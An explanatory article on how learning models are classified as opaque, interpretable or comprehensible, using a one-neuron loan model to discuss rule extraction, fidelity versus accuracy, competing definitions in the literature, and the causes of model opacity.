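# Opaque, Interpretable and Comprehensible Learning Models

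## Learned models, neurons and rules

A learning model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a mapping it has fitted to data. A bank may use one to sort loan applications, and a hospital may use one to flag suspicious scans. A developer chooses a general form with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples. Models often give good answers for reasons that are hard to find, so researchers classify them as opaque, interpretable or comprehensible according to how much of the mapping a user can follow. The user may be a developer, an expert in the field or someone whose application the model has turned down.

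In the most common kind of training, each example pairs an input with its right answer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the procedure that most neural networks still use in some version. The weights, which are the adjustable numbers, start at small random values. The program runs every example through the model and adds up the error:

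E = ½ Σ (output − right answer)²

It then calculates how E would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. After many sweeps through the examples, the error stops falling and training ends. The weights are then fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. This function from inputs to outputs is the model's learned mapping.

### A neuron and a loan decision

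A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function φ:

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The simplest activation function is a step, which gives 1 when the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Training by small corrections needs a function with a usable slope, so developers mostly choose either the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth S-shaped curve, or the rectified linear function max(0, z), where z is the total. As Rumelhart and colleagues note, a bias is a threshold with the opposite sign. A neuron with a bias of −1.5 and a step function outputs 1 when its weighted inputs add up to more than 1.5.

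For example, a loan model might consist of one such neuron with three yes/no inputs, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The inputs record whether the applicant has a job (j), has defaulted on a loan (d) and has savings (s). In this invented example, the weights are 2, −3 and 1, and the bias is −1.5, so the model approves a loan when 2j − 3d + s is greater than 1.5. The inputs allow eight kinds of applicant.

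| Job (j) | Past default (d) | Savings (s) | 2j − 3d + s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuse |

Only two rows end in approval, the two where the applicant has a job and no past default. The whole mapping is therefore equivalent to one rule: if the applicant has a job and no past default, approve; otherwise, refuse.

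Savings never change the decision in this model, although they carry a weight of 1. Without savings, the possible sums are −3, −1, 0 and 2. Savings raise them to −2, 0, 1 and 3, but this moves none of them across the threshold of 1.5. Someone reading the formula could easily conclude, wrongly, that savings help an applicant. The mapping from inputs to decisions also doesn't determine the weights, because a neuron that approves when j − d is greater than 0.5 gives the same eight answers without using savings.

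### Rules

The sentence about jobs and defaults is a rule, an if-then statement. Its conditions ("has a job", "has no past default") are called antecedents, and its conclusion ("approve") is called the consequent. In the notation of *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), the rule is IF (j ∧ ¬d) THEN approve, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". "Otherwise refuse" is what Molnar's textbook chapter *Decision Rules* calls a default rule, which applies when no other rule does. Without it, six of the eight applicants would get no answer. Other kinds of rule include M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of their N antecedents are true.

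Molnar considers rules probably the most interpretable of all prediction models, provided that the antecedents refer to things the reader understands, each rule has few of them, and there are not too many rules. The if-then form alone adds little interpretability. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, shows that any single neuron with a threshold can be written as "if the output reaches the threshold, then 1, else 0". For the loan model this yields "if 2j − 3d + s is greater than 1.5, then approve", which only restates the original formula. The useful step is to replace the sum with antecedents that mean something to an applicant.

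Writing out every case worked for the loan model, but it becomes impractical with more inputs because each additional yes/no input doubles the number of rows in the table. Twenty inputs produce 1,048,576 rows, and thirty produce more than a billion.

### Hidden neurons

A single neuron can compute the loan rule, but it can't compute some mappings with three yes/no inputs. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the example "if x then y else z", where the output is y when x is yes and z when x is no. No choice of weights and threshold lets a single neuron compute this.

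- It must answer yes when x and y are yes and z is no, so a + b > t. It must also answer yes when only z is yes, so c > t. Together these give a + b + c > 2t.
- It must answer no when x and z are yes and y is no, so a + c ≤ t. It must also answer no when only y is yes, so b ≤ t. Together these give a + b + c ≤ 2t.

The two results contradict each other, so no choice of weights will do.

The remedy is to arrange neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The network then computes a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where each f is one layer. Neurons between the input and the final output are called hidden neurons. Two hidden neurons can solve the puzzle, and one can set them by hand so that the network is easy for anyone to read. The first computes max(0, x + y − 1), which is active only when x and y are both yes. The second computes max(0, z −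 x), which is active only when z is yes and x is no. The output neuron outputs yes if either is active.

Training on the same eight cases produced different neurons from the hand-made ones. In the run that *Feedforward Neural Networks* reports, the first hidden neuron became max(0, 2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74). Across the eight cases, it is active except when x is no and z is yes, and the output neuron gives it a negative weight. It is therefore an inverted version of the second hand-made neuron. The network is right to within 1% in every case, but the textbook says that even here it is difficult to explain why the network works, and that another run can give quite different weights.

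Hidden neurons are difficult to interpret because developers don't assign their roles. A developer decides what the inputs and outputs represent, but the states of hidden neurons are, as Rumelhart and colleagues put it, "not specified by the task". Training determines them by reducing the error. Hidden neurons can still learn meaningful features. Rumelhart's group trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input neuron, so the input didn't indicate nationality or generation. After training, one hidden neuron mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network was trained on 100 of the 104 family facts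 and got the remaining four right. People had to work out what the neurons represented afterwards by inspecting the weights in a layer that used six neurons to represent the person.

Useful networks are larger. Even the textbook's classroom exercise, a network for recognizing handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 407,050 weights and biases. It classifies 97% of new digits correctly.

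### Accuracy and fidelity

A rule that describes a network of that size will usually match it only in part, and there are two ways to score the rule. Accuracy is the share of cases in which it gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. El Mekkaoui and colleagues put the difference in terms of the yardstick, which is the true outcome for accuracy and the network's prediction for fidelity. (Molnar computes a rule's accuracy only over the cases that meet its antecedents. Here it covers all cases.)

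The loan model shows how much a rule's fidelity can differ from its accuracy. Suppose that one applicant of each of the eight kinds gets a loan, and that only the four with a job repay it. The model is then right in six cases out of eight, since it would have refused two people who repaid. The rule "job and no past default" has a fidelity of 100% and shares the model's accuracy of 75%. The cruder rule "job" has a fidelity of only 75% but an accuracy of 100%. The second rule is the better lending policy, but it misdescribes what the model does for everyone with a job and a past default.

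Rules with complete fidelity to a model match its every output, so they have the same accuracy and make the same mistakes. *NN2Rules* (2022) is designed to achieve this by breaking a network down completely into a list of rules. Keeping only some of the rules makes the list easier to understand but loses some fidelity and a little accuracy.

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes rules that explain a model, which should be judged by fidelity, from rules meant to predict well on new cases, which should be judged by accuracy. It also notes that earlier work on tree ensembles, which are models that combine many decision trees, compared methods by predictive performance and left out fidelity. High accuracy in that work is therefore not evidence that the rules describe the model.

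A single fidelity figure can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of cases. If only 20 of 1,000 applicants have both a job and a past default, the rule "job" agrees with the loan model 98% of the time and still misses the effect of a default entirely. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, found a comparable weakness in real data. They trained networks to find the boundaries in DNA between stretches that a cell keeps and stretches that it cuts out when making a protein, and then extracted rules from the networks. On the training examples, the rules from their own method agreed with the network 93% of the time overall, 95% where the network was right and 31% where it was wrong. The network was seldom wrong on these examples, so the low figure barely lowers the average, but a user who wants the rules to find the network's mistakes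 would be looking at those cases. On new examples the rules were more accurate than the network, much like the rule "job" above.

### The form that reaches the user

The loan mapping can now be written as a list of answers, a formula with weights or a rule. All three give the same result for every applicant, but they differ greatly in how useful they are to someone the lender has refused. An applicant with a job, savings and a past default who sees only the answer learns nothing about the reason. The formula gives 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, which is below the required 1.5, but the applicant must still work out what would have changed the result. The rule shows that the default caused the refusal and that more savings would not help.

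European law has begun to treat this difference as substantive. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, and suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the judgment, interprets it as also ruling out a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure. According to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026), people in France whose credit application fails after an automated analysis have been able to ask for an explanation and a human review since 20 November 2026.

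A developer at the lender may still prefer the formula because it includes details that the rule leaves out. The rule doesn't show that an applicant with a job and no savings clears the threshold by only 0.5. It also doesn't show that savings would start to affect decisions if the weight on a past default changed from −3 to −1, because the lender would then approve applicants with a job, a past default and savings.

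## Opaque, interpretable and comprehensible systems, and how they are ordered

The answer, the formula and the rule for the loan model correspond to three kinds of system that Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, called opaque, interpretable and comprehensible. Their short position paper took up a complaint by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton that papers kept using the word "interpretability" without an agreed meaning. Doran and colleagues did not rank the three kinds, although it is natural to read the names as a ranking with opaque systems lowest, interpretable ones in the middle and comprehensible ones highest. Whether they should have ranked them this way depends on what the ranking measures.

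### How four fields used the words

Doran and colleagues began by counting certain words in conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in four fields: language processing, neural networks, computer vision and cognitive science. They used a simple text search to find words containing "explain" or "explanation", "interpret" and "compreh", and scaled the counts to make years and conferences comparable.

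Cognitive scientists used these words clearly more often than the other three groups, perhaps because they aim to explain the mind. The neural-network papers showed some emphasis on explanation in 2008 and a slight rise in 2016. Doran and colleagues then listed the words that occurred unusually often within 20 words of an explanation term. In cognitive science these included "participant", "task" and "effect", while researchers in the other fields wrote about models and data. Language researchers mentioned features, examples and words, which could mean they explained decisions through examples. Neural-network researchers mentioned methods, algorithms and results, which suggests an interest in how a network gets from input to output. Computer-vision researchers fell between the language and neural-network groups.

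Doran and colleagues concluded that some researchers want to interpret a system, which means finding out how its mechanism works, while others want to comprehend how one particular input led to its output. Their word counts only weakly support this distinction. A search for "explain" also finds psychologists explaining an experiment and statisticians reporting how much variance a model explains, and the graphs for "interpret" and "compreh" looked much like the graph for "explain". The three researchers based the distinction on their own reading of the neighboring words, and its value depends on whether it helps to sort real systems.

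### Three definitions

A system is opaque when "the mechanisms mapping inputs to outputs are invisible to the user". The user gets an answer, as if from an oracle, with no indication of how or why. Doran and colleagues include both software that a company licenses to others while keeping its workings secret, and systems whose code can be inspected but gives no insight into how they get from input to output.

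A system is interpretable when the user can see its workings and "also study and understand how inputs are mathematically mapped to outputs", which takes some technical knowledge. One example is a regression model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The user can compare the weights to see how much each input counts. A support vector machine, in its simplest form, separates two classes with a straight boundary, and the user can check which side a case falls on. Doran and colleagues also include decision trees, which apply a series of tests to the input and reach an answer at the end of each branch. They doubt that most users could interpret a deep neural network, because it learns its own features and transforms them through non-linear functions.

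Even the simple examples are easy to misread, as the idle weight on savings in the loan model shows. Weights also depend on units, since income in thousands of euros gets a weight a thousand times larger than the same income in euros. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, therefore say that a reader of a linear model needs to know about normalized features, correlated features and the meaning of coefficients. Decision trees can be misread too. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite a study in which people looking at a drawing of a tree tended to pick the feature tested first as the most important, which can be wrong. A tree could test savings first and then, on both branches, approve exactly those applicants who have never defaulted. Savings would be at the top of the drawing, but only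 past defaults would affect the decision. Publishing a formula or a tree does not meet the definition unless the user also understands it.

A comprehensible system gives symbols along with its output. These are mostly words, but they can be pictures, and the user relies on them to connect the input with the output. In the paper's illustration, a system attaches the names of objects to a photograph, and the user notices that such objects often occur together in a factory. Doran and colleagues also mention pictures of the image patterns that parts of a vision network respond to. The user has to put the symbols together using background knowledge. This is easier in some cases than in others, so comprehensibility comes in degrees. It also varies between people, because they differ in how close a connection they require between symbols and output.

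Another of their examples, the t-SNE plot, fits this definition only loosely. t-SNE draws a flat map of complicated data, placing similar items close together. A lender could map its applicants this way and color them by decision. A cluster of refusals would suggest that those applicants have something in common, but the map has no words on it, so the user would have to find out what they share.

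A system can be opaque to one user and interpretable or comprehensible to another. Doran and colleagues use a doctor as their example. Most patients see a doctor as a kind of black box that turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis. When the doctor tells a patient about a few high-level indicators from the tests, without explaining how the tests work, the doctor resembles a comprehensible system. With colleagues, the doctor can explain in technical terms how the symptoms and results led to the diagnosis. The colleagues can then check whether each piece of evidence got a reasonable weight, as an analyst would with an interpretable model.

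The doctor may also simplify the explanation or leave out a worrying detail that doesn't affect treatment. For this reason, Doran and colleagues don't require explanations to be complete. The comparison works less well for a refused loan, because a lender with the same freedom could leave out the reason the applicant would want to contest.

### Two separate improvements

The diagram that accompanies the definitions has two arrows leading from the opaque system, one to the interpretable system and one to the comprehensible system. Doran and colleagues regard these as separate improvements, because an interpretable system must have visible workings, while a comprehensible system can stay opaque inside. Besold, who co-wrote the original paper, restated this a year later with Uckelman in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018). They describe interpretable systems as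 moving toward a "white box", whereas a comprehensible system may be a "communicating black box" whose output gives the user something to reason with. They also relaxed the definition of an interpretable system slightly, allowing the user whatever expertise, resources or tools the job requires.

On this reading, systems differ in whether the user can follow their workings and whether they give symbols. The three names cover the four possible combinations unevenly. "Opaque" is the name for a system with neither property, but it also describes the workings of a comprehensible system when the user can't follow them. A system with both properties, such as a short list of rules in plain words that the lender actually uses to make its decisions, has no name of its own.

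### A single scale of effort

The alternative is to rank systems by how much work they leave to the user. An opaque system leaves a task the user can't do at all, an interpretable one leaves some mathematics, and a comprehensible one leaves mostly reading. This ranking puts interpretable systems in the middle.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, support this order, although they don't draw a scale. They quote the 2017 definition of an interpretable system and object that, for models such as regression, it refers almost entirely to a mathematical property. Experts still have to extract knowledge from the model and interpret it. Comprehensibility, as Muggleton and colleagues use the word, requires no active interpretation and no technical understanding of the mapping. They measure it by having people study a program and then questioning them about it.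 Besold also co-wrote this paper, so the two readings don't come from opposing groups.

Sokol and Flach state the idea of a scale most explicitly. They describe a continuous spectrum of understanding, with "shades of black-boxiness" between the extremes, and define explainability as

explainability = reasoning (transparency | background knowledge)

Somebody has to reason about whatever is visible in the model, using what the user already knows. With a small decision tree, the user can do this by following the branches. A large tree is just as open to inspection, but few people can keep track of it. A program can then do part of the reasoning for the user without changing the tree. For example, it can find two neighboring leaves with different answers and report which condition separates them.

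*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto et al., 2025) likewise defines interpretability by the mental effort people need to give meaning to a system's workings or results. It notes that researchers often draw charts ranking types of model from less to more interpretable, and that these charts are informal because nobody has a measure of interpretability.

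Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehensibility. This contradicts the 2017 definition by Doran and colleagues, under which a system can be comprehensible while its workings stay hidden. The disagreement is partly about what the user must comprehend. Sokol and Vogt mean how the model operates, while Doran and colleagues mean how a given input relates to its output, which is less demanding.

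Sokol and Vogt's discussion also shows how much a user can learn about a model without seeing inside it. They accept that a counterfactual, a small change to the input that would have changed the output, can accurately describe a model's behavior even when a separate program finds it. For the applicant with a job, savings and a past default, the counterfactual is "without the default, you would have got the loan". Anyone who can submit two applications to the loan model, one with the default and one without, can check this without seeing the model's weights. Sokol and Vogt point out, however, that the counterfactual covers only one case.

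### Testing both readings

The table applies both readings to five systems. The user is a member of the public who has no technical training but can do the arithmetic for the loan formula. The image captioner is a network that classifies a photograph as "factory" and adds a sentence about what is in it.

| System | Can the user follow the workings? | Does it give symbols? | Kind | Work left to the user |
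|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model, answer only | No | No | Opaque | Impossible from one answer |
| Loan model, formula | Yes | Only the names of the inputs | Interpretable | Arithmetic |
| Loan model, rule | The mapping, but not the weights | Yes | Comprehensible | Reading |
| Image captioner | No | Yes | Comprehensible, opaque inside | Reading, then guessing |
| Large network with published weights | No, although they are open to view | No | Opaque | More than anyone can do |

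The single scale works well for the loan model. All three forms describe the same small mapping to the same person, and each takes the applicant less effort than the one before, so in this case the interpretable form is in the middle.

A scale that measures only effort can't distinguish a description of the mapping from a description of the picture. It would rank the image captioner as high as the loan rule, because a caption such as "workers beside a conveyor belt" is as easy to read as the rule. The applicant can use the rule to work out all eight answers in advance, but nobody can use the caption to predict how the network will classify the next photograph. The user may suppose that the conveyor belt led to the answer "factory" when the network was responding to the lighting.

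The large network shows that "visible" is a poor test of whether a system is interpretable. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of language models, sorts them by access to their parameters, calling open-weight models "transparent" and closed-weight models opaque. Under the 2017 definitions, a network is still opaque if its weights are published but nobody can follow them. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out that developers usually have access to the learned values and are often the first to ask for further explanations. The test in the table is therefore whether the user can follow the workings, and a large decision tree could fail it too.

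*Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that cannot be ranked on a single scale. An engineer wants to know when a machine will fail, and a model makes predictions from a series of temperature readings.

In one design, the model calculates quantities that the engineer already uses, such as thermal stress and wear, but connects them through a dense neural network. The engineer can read each value and can't see how one affected another. In the other design, the model updates a list of numbers z by multiplying it by a fixed table of weights A at every step:

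zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ

The mathematics is simple enough to study in full, but the numbers in z don't correspond to anything the engineer knows. The other design has meaningful quantities, but the connections between them are obscure. De Felice and colleagues conclude that opacity of structure and opacity of meaning are orthogonal, so a model can have either without the other. They require more than Doran's group does, because the meaningful quantities must be part of the calculation and a caption that only accompanies the output isn't enough.

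*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting the model with scientific knowledge. Newton's law of gravity has both properties. The features inside an image network may be interpretable without being explainable, since a researcher can display them and still not know what they mean physically. Gambhir and colleagues say that an explainable model that is not interpretable does not generally exist. A scientist has to identify some part or behavior of a model before relating it to anything else. They therefore treat the two properties as correlated.

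This seems to rule out the communicating black box, but Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability broadly enough to include approximating a model's behavior from outside. One of their examples is a fast but opaque substitute for a physics simulation. Researchers can test how it responds to different levels of noise and find where it becomes unreliable, which Gambhir and colleagues count as partial interpretation. Under the 2017 definition, its workings would still be hidden. Their objection does apply to a system whose words have no established connection with its behavior, because the user learns nothing about the model from those symbols.

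Even for the loan model, the ranking on the effort scale changes with the user's question. The rule suits an applicant who wonders whether savings would help, but a developer who wants to know how narrow a decision was needs the formula. Like the doctor's colleagues, that developer would put the interpretable form at the top. Interpretable systems are therefore halfway between opaque and comprehensible ones only for some users and some questions. The two-way reading classifies systems more accurately, provided that its first test is whether the user can follow the workings, not whether somebody has published them.

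### Rival vocabularies

Other researchers use the same words differently. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms, including "intelligibility" and "sensemaking", that researchers often use as synonyms and often leave undefined. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still describes the field's terms as largely interchangeable in practice. For someone comparing papers, the most important differences are what the symbols have to describe, which word goes with which idea, and whether the words apply to systems at all.

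Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define comprehensibility in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* as the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it has learned in a form that people understand. They take this from the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski, who wanted programs to produce symbolic descriptions like those a human expert might write, in pieces that a reader could understand one at a time. The loan rule meets this standard because it states what the model has learned, whereas a caption describes only one photograph. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call interpretability a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer as it stands. Explainability is active and covers anything done to clarify how the model functions. They define both relative to the audience.

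*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines comprehensibility as a system's ability to present information in a format that people can understand. This is closer to the definition from Doran's group, but it covers software in general, not just AI. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a survey of more than 50 earlier surveys, also requires comprehensible AI to be interactive, which would exclude both the captioner and a printed loan rule. The user must be able to explore the system's workings step by step or correct the system.

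In medicine, "interpretable" can mean something closer to what Doran and colleagues call "comprehensible". *Before the Clinic* (2025) uses "interpretability" for the degree to which a user can sense the cause of a decision and predict the result. It uses "understandability" for knowing how the system works, which is closer to Doran and colleagues' "interpretable". For an intensive care doctor who receives a patient's risk of death, interpretability means seeing which of the patient's characteristics raised the score, without needing deep knowledge of the algorithm. A hospital that asks a supplier for an interpretable system could therefore get a formula when it wanted a list of reasons.

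A further group of definitions describes what people or programs do with a system. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, build on earlier work by Ciatto's group and start from an agent A, which may be a person or a program, and an object X:

- Interpreting X means that A assigns a subjective meaning to X.
- Explaining X means producing details or reasons from which A obtains a more interpretable object, X′.

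If X is the loan neuron with its weights, X′ can be the rule about jobs and defaults. Under these definitions, extracting a rule from a network is an act of explaining, as Ciatto and colleagues say. They call explainability and interpretability basically orthogonal, because explaining is an activity while interpretability concerns the effort of finding meaning. But explaining can produce something that takes less effort to interpret.

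*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) also defines acts instead of sorting AI systems into separate classes. An analyst reads meaning from the data, the model and its output, then selects part of it and passes it on to a recipient, who reads meaning from that account. In the loan case, the developer studies the weights, the lender writes a letter, and the applicant reads the letter. The applicant may misunderstand a letter that the developer considers clear. This approach explains why the doctor can be of two kinds at once, since the doctor gives one account to patients and another to colleagues. Unlike the earlier definitions, however, it gives buyers no way to describe the products themselves when comparing them.

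### Whether fidelity makes the distinction unnecessary

In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) argue that the distinction between interpretable and comprehensible systems is unnecessary in practice. They reason that if users can't access a model's inner workings, this limits how accurately any explanation can describe the model, and that fidelity already measures this loss of accuracy.

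Their own scheme assesses an explanation on interpretability and fidelity, each of which has two parts. An explanation is interpretable if it is clear (it gives a single rationale that is similar for similar cases) and parsimonious (it is compact). It has fidelity if it is complete (it contains enough information to compute the output for a given input) and sound (it is true to the model). Fidelity in this sense is broader than the share of cases in which a description and a model agree.

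The scheme works well for the case that the single scale couldn't handle. The loan rule is clear and compact, and the user can compute every answer from it. The caption may be just as clear and compact, but it is incomplete, because nobody can compute the answer "factory" from it without adding assumptions. Markus and colleagues can therefore rank the rule above the caption without asking whether the workings are visible.

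The weak point of the argument is the step from hidden workings to low fidelity. An outsider who could submit all eight kinds of application to the loan model could write down a rule with 100% fidelity without seeing the weights. Conversely, anyone may inspect the weights of the classroom network for handwritten digits, but that doesn't provide a short and faithful description of it. The argument is stronger for larger mappings, where an outsider can't try every case and access to the workings might offer a shortcut.

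A rule can also match every answer and still miss something that matters to a developer. The rule about jobs and defaults has perfect fidelity both to the loan neuron and to the simpler neuron that ignores savings. Yet changing the weight on a past default can make savings affect the first neuron's answers, but never the second's. Markus and colleagues could reply that a sound explanation must match the calculation as well as the answers. But somebody would have to look inside the model to check that, so it matters again whether the workings are visible.

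The lender can measure fidelity by comparing the rule with the model on as many applications as it likes. A refused applicant who receives the rule can check it only against their own case and must trust the lender about the rest. Markus and colleagues note that an intrinsically interpretable model has guaranteed fidelity because the model serves as its own explanation. A comprehensible system with hidden workings has no such guarantee, so somebody has to test whether its symbols match its behavior. This practical difference follows from how the two kinds of system are defined.

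Besold and Uckelman observe that replacing a learned model with a more comprehensible representation, such as a pruned decision tree or M-of-N rules extracted from a network, usually means losing some fidelity. The result often remains quite technical, so the user may get a less accurate account of the model and still need an expert to read it. Besold and Uckelman add that an explanation which leaves out the details of the underlying algorithm may cause difficulties over legal liability. A patient may be content with a simplified account of a diagnosis, but a court deciding who was at fault may need to know how the system actually reached the diagnosis.

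## What makes a model opaque to its user

Under Doran and colleagues' definition, a system can be opaque because its owner keeps its workings secret or because nobody learns anything from looking at them. A court order can help only with secrecy. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Burrell (2016) identified three causes of opacity: companies and governments keep models secret, users lack technical training, and large learned models work in a way that doesn't fit human reasoning.

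Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a function as a black box only if it is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. This leaves out people who could follow a model if they knew more mathematics. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, keep all three of Burrell's causes and describe them as limits on access. In their sense, a person has access to part of a system only if that person can find it and say what role it plays in the whole.

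### Three causes and their remedies

When the cause is secrecy, the user lacks information that somebody else has or could get. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this shallow opacity and gives the example of a bank that tells a customer only that "the system has decided", although it could find out why. The remedy is to disclose the information. If the lender in the earlier example publishes its formula but not its training data, the learned mapping is no longer secret, but the applicant still can't tell which past borrowers gave a default its weight of −3. Facchini and Termine treat training data as a separate source of opacity, and note that developers may withhold them for ethical as well as commercial reasons.

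Publishing the formula also doesn't help applicants who can't read it. A lender can realistically teach its own staff to read it, but hardly everyone who wants a phone contract, so in practice someone who can read the formula restates it, for example as the rule about jobs and defaults. The applicant then has to trust the restatement.

No amount of training is enough for a large model. An expert could print out every weight of the classroom network for handwritten digits, but nobody could keep them all in mind or work out how they combine. Here the user lacks capacity, and only a shorter description can help. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares this to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings* on one page, since the shorter the summary, the more it has to leave out. Some methods can remove 19 of every 20 weights from a network with only a small drop in performance, but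 a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. Søgaard suggests choosing the description that minimizes

disagreement with the model + λ × size of the description

where λ expresses how much the user values brevity. For the loan model, one can count disagreements over the eight kinds of applicant and measure size by the number of conditions. The rule "job and no past default" never disagrees with the model and has two conditions, so it scores 2λ. "Refuse everyone" has no conditions and disagrees with the model about two kinds of applicant, so it scores 2. Any rule with one condition scores at least 2 + λ, which is always worse. Once λ is greater than 1, the best description is therefore "refuse everyone". It has a fidelity of 75%, but it hides the only thing that an applicant would want to know.

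### Different users, different questions

What a user lacks also depends on what the user is trying to do. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Carlos Zednik starts from a definition by Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations in science. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be elements the person could cite to explain the output or some other part of the process. The relevant elements vary with the person's role, which he shows with the example of a system that estimates the risk of a loan, using roles from earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues.

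| Role | Person | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bank teller | Dates of birth go in as year, month, day |
| Executor | Back-office employee | An output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors led to the decision |
| Data-subject | Past borrower | Which personal data the training set contains |
| Examiner | Regulator | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace to high risk |
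| Creator | Software engineer | Which internal variables connect inputs to outputs |

Zednik matches these roles with four questions. Operators mostly ask what the system does, meaning which output it gives for which input. Executors, examiners, applicants and past borrowers ask why, which for Zednik means what pattern in the world the system has learned. Creators ask how the system gets from input to output and sometimes where in the hardware this happens, and only these two questions require looking inside the system.

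He illustrates the "why" question with a story that is probably apocryphal. A network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks, but all the photographs of friendly tanks came from sunny days and all those of enemy tanks from cloudy ones, so it sorted the pictures correctly by the weather. An officer deciding whether to fire needs to know that the network relies on the weather, but couldn't learn this from a list of weights without the engineer's skills.

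Zednik matches roles with questions a little too neatly. He says that European data protection law lets applicants ask "why" but not "what". Yet an applicant deciding whether to apply again wants to know what the system would output if the data were different, which is a question about the mapping itself.

Facchini and Termine argue that the meaning of "opaque" changes with context. Most computer scientists consider a deep neural network more opaque than a set of rules. Researchers who model human vision often consider the network less opaque, because it can show how a roughly brain-like structure might produce vision, while rules only imitate the result. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation leads to a disease may find a network and a decision tree equally opaque, since neither describes the biological mechanism.

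Facchini and Termine call the biologist's problem link opacity, because the user can't learn enough from the model about the thing it represents. They distinguish it from access opacity, which concerns how the system works, and from semantic opacity, which arises when the system stores or processes information in a form that means nothing to the user. Calling the biologist's problem opacity stretches the word, however, because a biologist can read every branch of a small decision tree and predict all its answers. The missing knowledge is about cells, and experiments might provide it, but more information about the tree would not. Similarly, a lender's rule about past defaults can be perfectly clear without showing whether an old default makes a person less likely to repay.

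Opacity can also spread from a model to the organization that uses it. Crooked Timber's *on humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of llms* (2026) argues that when organizations build language models into administrative work, the models replace steps that people could previously have examined. For example, a regulator examining a lender that uses such a model may no longer have a clerk's checklist to inspect.

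### Models that are too large for everyone

Other writers treat opacity as a property of the model rather than of its relation to a user. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), for example, describes any system based on neural networks as opaque in practice and in principle. That is too broad, because the loan model is a neural network with one neuron.

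Søgaard calls a model inference-opaque when even experts can't tell from inspecting it why it generally gives a certain output for a certain input. Writers have blamed five properties of deep networks for this: they are large, they calculate with continuous values, they are non-linear, their hidden neurons have no assigned meaning, and they learn from small batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a small model that everyone finds transparent and asking whether the model becomes opaque.

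Only size makes a model opaque to its user. If a small model sorts film reviews by counting words and finds eight positive words and four negative ones, a person can grasp that the positive words outweigh the negative ones. Nobody can do this with thousands of relevant words, or follow a decision tree with millions of branches. The other properties matter less. People cope with non-linearity in many tax systems, where a higher rate applies above a threshold. A hidden neuron that combines two inputs is no more mysterious than mass, which combines volume and density. The order of training matters only to the separate question of how the data produced the weights.

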